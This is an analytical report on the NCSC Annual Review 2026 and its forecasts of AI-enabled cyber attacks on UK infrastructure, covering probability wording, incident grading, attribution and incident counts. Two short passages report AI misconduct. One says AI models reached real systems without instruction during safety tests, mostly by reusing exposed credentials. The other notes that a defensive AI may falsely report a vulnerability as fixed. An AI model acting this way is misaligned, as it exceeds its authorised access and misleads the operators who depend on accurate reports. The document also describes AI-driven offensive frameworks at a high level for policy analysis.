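# China, Russia and cybercriminals as AI-enabled threats in the NCSC Annual Review 2026

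## The NCSC, its review and how it words its judgements

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. On 3 November 2026 it published its Annual Review 2026, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, which covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web, reports that the NCSC calls China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing the UK. The NCSC also judges that China highly likely has the intent to use AI against critical national infrastructure (CNI), the facilities and services a country depends on, and is the state best placed to do so. It names Russia as the most audacious cyber threat today. Its main claim about criminals is that attackers are highly likely to use "AI-powered malware" in a ransomware attack on CNI by 2028. Ransomware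 is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

The ransomware forecast does not name an attacker. A state could use ransomware, but it is mostly a criminal business, so the forecast is naturally read as being about criminals. The review also names Iran, whose groups the NCSC associates with indiscriminate disruption at scale. This report does not cover Iran separately because the review's forecast of routine AI use by states names only China and Russia and refers to the rest as "other nation states".

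### What the NCSC can see and what outsiders can check

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which collects and analyses communications and other electronic signals. In a brochure for organisations under attack, the NCSC stresses that it is neither a police force nor a regulator, and that its advice is free and confidential. A company can therefore report a break-in to the NCSC without reporting it to the body that might fine it. So the NCSC learns about attacks both from victims who ask it for help and from GCHQ, which may be watching the attackers.

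The NCSC's analysts form a unit called NCSC Assessment. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says at the start that the unit draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. A security company can find malware on its customers' machines, and an academic can measure what an AI model can do, but neither is well placed to know what a foreign intelligence service plans to do next. The claim that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against CNI therefore probably relies heavily on classified intelligence.

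People outside government cannot inspect the evidence behind the NCSC's judgements, because the NCSC sits within an intelligence agency and the information it holds is exempt from Freedom of Information requests. The *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), require government analysts to keep their work free of political influence and to reference it fully, so that an auditor can trace the evidence for every judgement. The public sees the judgements without these references. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the NCSC's previous AI forecast in May 2025, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported. That forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, makes a series of judgements without citing any incidents.

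Critics can do little with material of this sort except question its motive. *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, notes that Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied similar accusations. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy. He dismissed the NCSC's claims as grandstanding and said it was Western countries that had pushed to turn advanced AI into a weapon. Xiao's claim about the West, even if true, would not show that the NCSC is wrong about China. The NCSC's access is a good reason to take its judgements seriously, but evidence anyone could examine would be a stronger one, and the difference matters most for claims about intent.

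### The threat chapter and the 2028 assessment

Two NCSC documents from November 2026 deal with AI and attackers, and they are easy to confuse. One is part of the review. The review's threat chapter, *Understanding the threat* (2026), includes a page on how threats have changed over the NCSC's ten years and another on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). According to the AI page's summary, AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they work.

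The other document is *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (the "2028 assessment"), a separate report by NCSC Assessment, issued with the review. It covers current trends in AI-enabled threats and their likely course to 2028, and follows assessments from January 2024 and May 2025. The AI page in the review has almost the same name as the May 2025 assessment, but they are different documents with different time horizons.

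Not every forecast that mentions 2028 comes from the 2028 assessment. Constantin and The Straits Times both credit the ransomware forecast to the review. In June 2026, months before the review, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* already reports the NCSC's judgement that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The review's "highly likely" refers to a different event, so it is not a revision of the earlier "likely".

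### The probability yardstick

Those phrases have fixed meanings set by the PHIA probability yardstick, which UK intelligence analysts use. The NCSC stated in its May 2025 assessment that it uses the yardstick for every assessment, judgement or prediction. The government published the probability range for each phrase in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
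|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The scale has gaps of about five percentage points between adjacent ranges and no phrase for an even chance, so an analyst has to judge whether an event is more or less likely than not. The guidance also discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgement without giving one.

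Journalists, and sometimes the NCSC's own press office, are less careful. In the ransomware forecast, "highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20% chance that no such attack comes by 2028. Constantin's text uses the right phrase, but the title her article shows to search engines says "likely", which would more than double the chance of no attack, to 25 to 45%. Guo and Li use "probably", which means the same as "likely" on the yardstick. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story on Horne's launch speech and the review, overstates the NCSC's judgement in its headline, which expresses no doubt, and understates it in its opening, which says "will likely face". The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the press release that went out with the review, also gives no probability in its headline, which has the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on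 critical infrastructure within two years".

The predicted event changed along with its odds, from one ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware somewhere in CNI to "AI cyberattacks" of any kind. ABC News also reported that Russia and China "will routinely use AI" for geopolitical ends, whereas the NCSC had called this highly likely.

UK analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from how likely they think the event is. The rating depends on the information they have, how rigorously they have tested it and how fast the subject is changing. An analyst may think an event 85% likely on thin evidence, and a low confidence rating would warn the reader that the estimate could soon change. The May 2025 assessment uses a yardstick phrase in nearly every judgement but gives no confidence ratings, although it states that "technical surprise is likely" in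 this field.

A single forecast of this kind is also hard to prove wrong. If 2028 passes without the attack, the NCSC can fairly say that it allowed for that outcome. Readers would need a long run of its forecasts to check whether events it calls "highly likely" happen eight or nine times in ten.

### Flaws, fixes, targets and attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use to get in. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. In the glossary to its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC defines a zero-day exploit as one that uses a vulnerability for which no patch exists, so even a diligent owner is exposed. It calls a vulnerability "known" once the supplier has issued a patch, after which attackers must look for systems whose owners have not installed it. The distinction matters in most arguments about AI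 and hacking, because a tool that finds new flaws and a tool that exploits old ones faster require different defences.

Computer Weekly gives hospitals, electricity, water and finance as examples of CNI, and Guo and Li cite a list from the Guardian that adds transport, defence and food. Ransomware in a hospital group or a large food distributor could therefore fulfil the NCSC's forecast even if it caused no power cuts.

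A state actor is a hacking group that belongs to a government or works on its behalf. The NCSC also uses a broader term, "advanced persistent threat", in its statistics. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* explains that the NCSC applies this term to highly capable criminal groups as well as nation states, so a count of incidents linked to advanced persistent threats can include attacks by criminals.

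### How the NCSC grades an incident

Only the NCSC's incident management team and its law enforcement counterparts, including the National Crime Agency, may categorise a cyber incident. They use a six-level scale dating from 2018, which the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out. COBR, in the first two rows, is the government's emergency committee.

| Category | What qualifies | Who leads the response |
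|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers and COBR, with the NCSC coordinating technical work |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, a large share of the population or the economy | NCSC, with COBR if necessary |
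| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | An attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large organisation or government | Law enforcement |
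| 6. Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a "nationally significant" incident is one in the top three categories. The NCSC counted 80 of them in the year the review covers. A serious attack on one large company is enough to qualify as Category 3, the lowest of the three, and so is an attack that put an essential service at considerable risk without disrupting it. Most cases are at this lower end. Security on Screen reports that only 18 of the 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025 were "highly significant".

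The grade depends on impact and risk. It does not show who attacked or whether they used AI, and a criminal gang can cause a Category 2 incident as readily as a state can.

### From technical overlap to a government statement

Attribution here means a public statement by a government or a researcher of who carried out an attack. It usually comes at the end of a long investigation. Investigators start with evidence such as the malware, the servers it contacted, the order of the intruder's actions and the choice of victim. They compare this with evidence from earlier intrusions. If enough of it matches, they treat the intrusions as the work of one group and give the group a name, often well before they know who its members are.

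Overlap between intrusions can mislead on its own, since attackers buy, steal and copy one another's tools and can plant false traces. It also only links one intrusion to another. Investigators need further evidence to link a group to a government, such as an intercepted message, a payment, or a careless login from an official building. An intelligence agency is better placed than a security company to obtain this evidence, but the published evidence tends to be thinnest on this point.

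Analysts then put a probability on the answer. The yardstick applies to past events as well as future ones, so "highly likely" in an attribution also means 80 to 90%, with a separate confidence rating. Ministers decide whether to make an attribution public, and they have diplomatic reasons to speak or to keep quiet. The absence of a public attribution is therefore poor evidence that no state was involved.

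Public statements about who was behind an attack vary in how specific they are. The UK and the EU blamed a particular unit, Centre 16 of Russia's FSB security service, for the attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Other statements name a country but describe the hackers only as "state-affiliated", which leaves open whether they were officials or contractors. Totals are less specific still. Horne said at RUSI that three-quarters of attacks on CNI over the past year trace back to hostile states, but outsiders cannot check that figure without a list of the cases it covers.

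Governments also build on one another's attributions. In autumn 2024, American authorities reported that actors affiliated with the Chinese state had compromised US telecoms networks. Launching that year's review, Horne (2024) started from the American finding and said that, because telecoms networks are so interconnected, there was "almost certainly" a threat to UK data as well. That phrase, which means a probability of 95% or more, applied to the threat to UK data and not to the attribution to China.

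## Intelligence judgements on how attackers will use AI by 2028

The NCSC made two forecasts for 2028 in the review. The first is of a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure (CNI), which The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, traces to the review's AI page. In the second, the NCSC judged that China, Russia and other nation states are highly likely to "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then, as quoted in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026).

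In June, Horne forecast that attacks on known flaws in old technology were "likely" by 2028. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government told Parliament on 8 July that the NCSC considered such attacks highly likely. Either the NCSC raised its estimate within weeks, or someone misstated it.

| Judgement | Probability phrase | Where the NCSC's view appeared |
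|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK CNI by 2028 | Highly likely | Review |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Review |
| China intends to use AI for operations against UK CNI | Highly likely | Review and launch speech |
| China is the state best placed to do so | None given | Review and launch speech |
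| AI multiplies what skilled attackers can do | Almost certain | Review, as Constantin reports it |
| AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity | Highly likely | Review's AI page |
| AI fundamentally changes the goals of hostile actors | Unlikely | Review's AI page |
| Attackers use AI against known flaws in old CNI technology by 2028 | Likely, later highly likely | June lecture, then July parliamentary answer |

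The analysts behind the 2028 assessment probably supplied the review's forecasts as well.

The Straits Times quotes Horne as saying at the launch, "We know that China highly likely has the intent", and then stating without qualification that China is "best positioned" to act on it. The probability therefore applies only to intent. The newspaper's opening paragraph wrongly applies it to capability, calling China "likely the best equipped", and leaves out intent, which is the more contestable of the two judgements.

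Some coverage ran the two 2028 forecasts together. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, wrote that UK infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, "probably from Russia, China, and other hostile nation states". The NCSC forecast a ransomware attack, without saying there would be several or naming an attacker. It separately forecast that states would use AI routinely, but not that they would use it on British infrastructure. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) likewise puts criminals, China and Russia into one sentence about attacks on CNI. The merged version is more alarming than either forecast and could mislead people preparing for attacks. A hospital that expects ransomware needs backups that an attacker cannot reach, but monitoring matters more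 than backups against a state that wants to stay hidden in its network for years.

### What would count as fulfilling each forecast

The deadline for the ransomware forecast is unclear. EconoTimes words it as "by 2028", which strictly means before 1 January 2028. The NCSC's own press release says "within two years", which would move the deadline to November 2028 and lengthen the forecast window from 14 months to about 24.

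"AI-powered malware" could mean malicious software written with the help of an AI model, or software that calls on a model as it runs. The wider meaning makes the forecast fairly safe. Programmers of every kind now use AI, so the prediction comes close to saying that ransomware will hit some part of CNI by 2028. It would also be difficult to confirm, because investigators who recover malware often cannot tell how its author wrote it. The narrower meaning makes the forecast bolder but easier to verify, since the software would have to contain a model or contact one.

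Many plausible attacks would fit neither meaning. Joshua Marpet of the security company Finite State, in comments published by The IT Nerd, expects criminals to use a small AI model to write an email that plays on sorrow, pity or urgency. If an employee at a water company clicked a link in such an email and let in ordinary ransomware, AI would have been essential to the attack even though the malware was not AI-powered.

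The forecast about states is weaker than it sounds. The NCSC had already said in January 2024 that attackers of all types, state and non-state, were using AI to varying degrees. The review adds only the word "routinely", without saying how much use that means. An intelligence service that drafts all its deceptive emails with a chatbot would arguably fit that description today. Outsiders could check the forecast only if a government or an AI company published what it had seen, so the NCSC may end up being the only one able to judge whether it came true.

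The claim about China's intent concerns the present, so it has no deadline. It would be supported if the UK publicly attributed an AI-enabled operation against British critical national infrastructure to China. The absence of such an operation would be only weak evidence against it, because a state can hold an intention for years without acting on it. The word "operations" covers both spying on a power company and turning off the power.

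### How the NCSC expects AI to help

The NCSC says AI speeds up work that attackers already do. The IT Nerd lists this work as reconnaissance (finding out what systems and staff a target has), social engineering (tricking people into giving access), discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. ABC News reports that the NCSC thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities.

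Speed alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. When a supplier issues a patch, attackers learn that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. They then try to build an exploit before owners install the patch. Suppose a company patches once a month and attackers used to need six weeks. If AI cuts that time to two days, attackers can exploit the flaw before the company patches it, even though the company is no more careless than before. The NCSC also warns that AI-assisted discovery could let attackers exploit weaknesses before organisations deploy patches.

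The NCSC's most confident judgement, Constantin reports, is that AI is "almost certain" to act as a force multiplier for skilled attackers. This fits its May 2025 assessment, in which it expected skilled people to keep directing the tools and checking their work. On this account, experienced teams gain more than novices, because a model can suggest many ways into a network but a person has to choose the target and decide what to do once inside.

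It also suggests that states should benefit before most criminals. In January 2024 the NCSC set out the expected gains by type of attacker and judged that the more sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to be restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources. Those are the intelligence services of large states and perhaps a few criminal groups. Other attackers would get help with research and with writing more convincing emails.

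The gap has since narrowed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC blog post of 24 November about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out a series of hacking steps on its own. Security testers originally built them to probe their clients' defences, but the NCSC said attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download and run an open model, so no company can cut off a user who misuses it.

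A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by tests in which two AI models broke into a well-defended simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that open models will likely reach comparable ability during 2027. If so, criminals will have it before or around the ransomware forecast's deadline, however one reads the date. That timing supports the forecast more strongly than anything in its wording.

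The NCSC links states' use of AI to geopolitical goals, while ransomware gangs want money, and it thinks AI is unlikely to change either motive. Its forecasts therefore amount to more espionage and extortion from familiar sources, at a lower cost per attempt.

### Horne's argument about old flaws

At the launch, Horne warned that the UK faces "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, well before 2028. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, so the NCSC's most urgent prediction has no stated probability.

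He attributed the expected rise to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long, which attackers could now use AI to find and exploit at a once unimaginable scale. AI had not, he said, "invented new ways to attack us". His examples of "tech on the cheap" were companies that run systems past the end of their supported life or put off upgrades to save money (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC says in the review that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists.

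Evidence from actual attacks mostly supports him. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. In its November blog post, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel". It thought good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. In most cases where AI models accidentally got into real systems during safety tests this summer, they also used basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

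This evidence is biased, though, because the NCSC only learns of attacks that somebody notices, and new techniques are harder to notice than old ones. The NCSC also exists partly to persuade organisations to improve their basic security, and Horne's argument suits that purpose. Horne may still be right, but both points are reasons not to treat the lack of reported novel attacks as proof that there are none.

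Horne's evidence that AI is changing the field fits his explanation less well. He said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Owners could not have tolerated those flaws for years if nobody had found them. ABC News reported a clearer example from the week before the launch, when AI-assisted research found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. Until the fix was released, a company that had installed every available patch was as exposed as any other.

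The word "tolerated" can be stretched to cover undiscovered flaws, since software companies have long sold products they knew would contain them, and customers accepted this. Martin notes that the government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products, which would shift more of the cost to suppliers. But selling flawed software is a different problem from running obsolete systems, and executives will not solve it by replacing old equipment.

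On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)". Until recently, a company that patched within a week would have seemed diligent. Horne's account describes the attacks of 2026 well, but it is a less reliable guide to 2028, when the problem may be flaws that attackers exploit before anyone has time to patch them.

### Whether defenders keep the advantage

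The NCSC says in the review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or operate the systems under attack, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour in them. An intruder has to work in somebody else's network and avoid standing out. The NCSC adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on direction, investment and disciplined use of AI.

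Six weeks earlier, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had sounded much less hopeful. He wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", for two main reasons that Martin sets out in the September article. First, an exploit either works or does not, and automated systems learn well from such clear signals, which defenders often lack. Second, mistakes do defenders more harm. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, but a defender's faulty patch or firewall rule may shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which is slow.

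The two positions can be partly reconciled if the NCSC means that defenders have the greater advantages and Chismon means that they cannot yet use them. But they conflict over more than timing, because the NCSC lists the power to change a system as one of those advantages and Chismon considers that power too risky to give to a machine.

Delays in patching do the most harm in critical national infrastructure (CNI). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told The IT Nerd that operators have a rational reason to leave equipment unpatched, because a patch that disables a controller at a water treatment works causes an outage, and few people know which pumps can safely stop for five minutes. AI does not help operators work that out any faster. Krell said of the government's new spending, "Discovery was never the hard part". His criticism fits the planned £70 million NERV Centre, which will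 use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy. It applies less to Cyber Shield, a £60 million network of defensive AI agents, which Martin reports will initially concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks.

Monitoring is the best-supported part of the defenders' advantage so far. The NCSC found that attacks using the agentic frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that quieter tools may follow. In its December post it again expected that AI attacks on company networks would likely be detectable. Monitoring helps only organisations that have it in place and respond to alerts in time.

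EconoTimes cites comments to the Guardian by Alan Woodward, who teaches cyber security at the University of Surrey. Woodward thought defenders could use advanced AI to repair their own weaknesses, but that without such tools "the bad guys will beat them to it". The government has access to these tools, but a small water company or a hospital's software supplier may not. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the government used frontier models on its own networks and found hundreds of potential security issues.

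### How the forecasts have changed since 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected attackers to improve their existing methods and thought easier access to AI would likely add to the global ransomware threat. It assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI in that time.

The expectation about existing methods has held up well. The expectation about volume is hard to assess because the NCSC's incident grades do not show whether attackers used AI. The first sign of a breakthrough in attack tests came shortly after the two-year forecast period ended. KBY Technologies notes that before April 2026 no publicly released model had completed an earlier, easier simulated attack from the AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the tests behind the NCSC's December post.

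In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. It expected a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged.

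It also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. With a few weeks left, this is the judgement that recent evidence challenges most. In the December tests, AI models carried out whole advanced attacks without human help, although nobody was defending the network. The models that reached real systems over the summer did so without anyone telling them to, but mostly by simple methods. It is less clear whether anyone has carried out an attack on a real victim that was both fully automated and advanced. A confirmed case would not show that the forecast was bad, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

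In 2025 the NCSC judged greater efficiency almost certain, while on the review's AI page it judges greater speed, scale and efficiency only highly likely. The newer judgement covers more, and the NCSC still calls the benefit to skilled attackers almost certain, so the change in wording is not a retreat. The larger change is in how specific the forecasts are. The earlier assessments mostly described trends, which are hard to get wrong, whereas in the ransomware forecast the NCSC names a type of attack, a target and a date.

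The NCSC's language has become looser since the review. In December it called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic security standards. That phrase is not on the probability yardstick. In the same post, the NCSC said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date, which may include its own May 2025 assessment.

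### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US had already given a shorter timescale in a joint statement on frontier models on 22 June 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, says that the agencies expected advanced AI to increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months, and wanted the leaders of these organisations, as well as their technical staff, to take charge of it. Most reports quoted the line "The timeline is not years, it is months."

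The agencies were right about defenders' work, which changed within months as suppliers issued patches at record rates. Attacks changed more slowly. Martin reported in September, and again on 3 November, that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These reports can all be true, because attackers who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not necessarily the total. The Five Eyes statement is consistent with all of these reports because it predicted a transformation without describing it.

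### Reactions to the forecasts

None of the four practitioners in The IT Nerd's article doubted that the ransomware attack would come, and two thought the NCSC was late. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that many organisations had treated AI-powered attacks as a vague problem for the future when "that problem is here right now". Marpet objected to the idea of a warning at all, saying "It's already happening." All four work for companies in the security business, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Marpet's claim is also about AI in attacks generally, and is not evidence that anyone has used AI-powered malware against British infrastructure.

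Marpet's own figures give some reason to doubt the narrower reading of the forecast. He said a new zero-day exploit might cost $10,000, whereas an AI-written email and some simple code take 20 minutes and cost nothing. Criminals who can get in that cheaply have little need for malware that runs on AI. But he also put the cost of a powerful private AI system running free Chinese models at about $120,000, which one or two successful ransoms would repay. A gang with money to invest could therefore experiment.

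Darin Fredde of Ridge Security accepted the warning but cautioned against confusing AI-assisted attacks with fully autonomous ones. He saw the danger in familiar methods becoming faster and available to more people, which is close to the NCSC's own view. He was similarly cautious about AI in defence, where an AI system may report that it has fixed a vulnerability that attackers can still exploit.

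## Incident counts from September 2025 to August 2026

Nationally significant incidents, those in the top three of the NCSC's six severity categories, fell by about 61% in the year the review covers. The review's totals are from Constantin, and those for the year before are from two news stories on the previous annual review, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*.

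| | Sept 2024 to Aug 2025 | Sept 2025 to Aug 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | up 6% |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 | down 21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | down 61% |
| Nationally significant incidents per week | 3.9 | 1.5 | down 61% |
| Nationally significant share of supported incidents | 48% | 24% | halved |
| Highly significant incidents | 18 | not found | unknown |

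The NCSC received slightly more reports but had to help with only 18% of them, down from 25%. The fall came entirely from nationally significant incidents. Supported incidents below that level rose 14%, from 225 to 257.

The fall is smaller over a longer period. Infosecurity Magazine reports 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, so the latest total is about a tenth lower than two years earlier. The record 204 in the year between is the outlier, and that high count may need more explanation than the fall that followed.

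### Possible reasons for the fall

It is unclear why the total fell, or whether the NCSC changed its definitions or its way of counting.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the last two yearly totals. If incidents happened independently at a constant rate of 142 a year, the average of those totals, about 95% of yearly totals would fall within 24 of 142. The actual totals were each 62 away. But incidents are not independent. A single flaw in a popular product can let attackers into dozens of organisations within days, and one gang may attack many organisations in the same industry. A few such clusters could account for much of the record total in 2024–25.

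Changes in grading could also explain part of the difference. Most nationally significant incidents are in Category 3, where a case can qualify on "considerable" risk alone, which is a matter of judgement. A slightly stricter reading of the scale could have moved dozens of similar cases into Category 4 the following year, which would fit the rise in lower-graded incidents. Grading cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not change the total number of supported incidents, which fell by 92. The NCSC may also have left more cases to the police or to private security firms.

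The missing count of highly significant incidents would help to show how much the fall in the total matters. If that count stayed near 18, the fall came from less severe cases and matters less. If it dropped in proportion to the total, to about seven, the worst attacks became rarer.

### How a lower count fits a growing threat

According to the review, AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale" (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). If AI was already having this effect on a large scale during the year, one would expect more successful attacks, and probably more serious ones, but the NCSC's totals show only a small rise in reports and far fewer serious incidents.

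Timing explains some of the mismatch. The review's main warnings are about the future, and the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began in September, after the counting year ended, so those attacks will appear in next year's totals. The NCSC's account of the threat also draws on events abroad, such as the attack on Poland's energy grid, which UK incident counts don't include.

The fall is compatible with a growing threat, but the counts are not evidence of one. In October 2025 the jump to 204 made headlines as a sign of worsening danger. By the same reasoning, the drop to 80 would suggest the danger had eased. Both changes are better treated as weak evidence, because the total depends on victims' defences and the NCSC's grading as well as on what attackers do.

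Some of the coverage in 2025 also made the earlier figure sound worse than it was. CIR Magazine's headline reported four "highly significant" attacks a week, but the article gave 18 for the whole year, about one every three weeks. The law firm Slaughter and May described nationally significant incidents as ones that had caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. That is close to the definition of Category 1, and most of the 204 incidents were two levels below it.

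Figures from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fit the idea of a growing threat better. The ICO recorded 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September 2026, the most in any three months, according to *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). July and August fall within the review's year. Incidents in retail and manufacturing rose from 205 to 296 in a quarter, and those at charities and voluntary organisations rose from 79 to 145. The ICO's figures can include attacks far below national significance, such as one on a small charity, so both sets of figures can be right, and attacks may have become more common while the worst ones became rarer.

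The ICO's figures do not show that AI caused the rise. The regulator put most of the new cases in a catch-all category, "other cyber incidents", so the type of attack is unknown. Ransomware reports to the ICO have fallen from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, with 321 in the first nine months of 2026. The fall may partly reflect a change in method. Many gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it without locking any systems, and it is unclear whether the ICO counts that as ransomware. The security company Sophos told Martin that gangs had named about 350 British organisations on their extortion sites so far this year, roughly 50% more than last year. The gangs write these lists themselves, so they can exaggerate, and victims who pay quickly may never appear.

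### State-linked incidents

In April 2026 Horne said that the rate of incidents was "fairly steady" and that most were linked to states. If he meant that the rate of nationally significant incidents was steady compared with the year before, his statement is hard to reconcile with the final total of 80. At the previous year's rate of nearly four a week, the NCSC would have reached that total by late January and then recorded none for seven months. He may have meant that the rate was steady within the year, or he may have been referring to all the incidents the NCSC supports, which fell by only a fifth. A later change in grading would also explain the discrepancy.

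His June lecture gave more specific figures. RUSI reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting CNI "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, and believed that around 75% were linked to state actors. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* gives the same 12-month period. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), attributes all 200 to states and gives a shorter period, perhaps because "to May 2026" was misread as January to May. That rate would mean 480 such incidents a year, well above the 337 incidents of all kinds that the NCSC supported in the review's year.

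The June figures and the review's totals cover 12-month periods that overlap by nine months, so they can only be compared roughly. Still, about 150 state-linked incidents affecting CNI or its suppliers is nearly twice the number of nationally significant incidents from all causes. Many of the state-linked incidents must therefore have had a lower grade. Some would have involved a supplier and never reached the essential service, and others were perhaps intrusions that the victim stopped early.

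This suggests another way to reconcile the falling count with the NCSC's warnings. Ransomware usually causes more immediate disruption than spying, so ransomware attacks tend to be graded as more serious. If the NCSC's caseload shifted from criminals towards states, the number of serious incidents could fall while the long-term danger grew. Testing this would require the state-linked share for earlier years. Horne said that hostile states were "increasingly" targeting essential services, but a figure of 75% for a single year cannot show an increase.

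The 75% is also a share of the incidents the NCSC managed, not of all attacks on CNI. Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, victims and allied governments have good reason to bring it cases that look like the work of a state. An infrastructure company hit by an ordinary criminal gang may turn to the police or a private firm instead. States could therefore be responsible for well under three-quarters of all attacks on CNI.

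### How attackers got in

For large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, Constantin reports:

- exploiting applications that face the internet, such as a company's website or email server
- phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving access
- misusing valid accounts, often with stolen passwords
- exploiting remote services, which let staff connect from outside the office

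All four are decades old, and the figure supports the NCSC's argument that organisations should get the basics right before worrying about exotic attacks. The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), a page of the review, claims only that those basics are the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks we see today". Commodity attacks use cheap, widely available tools, but a determined intelligence service can use other methods.

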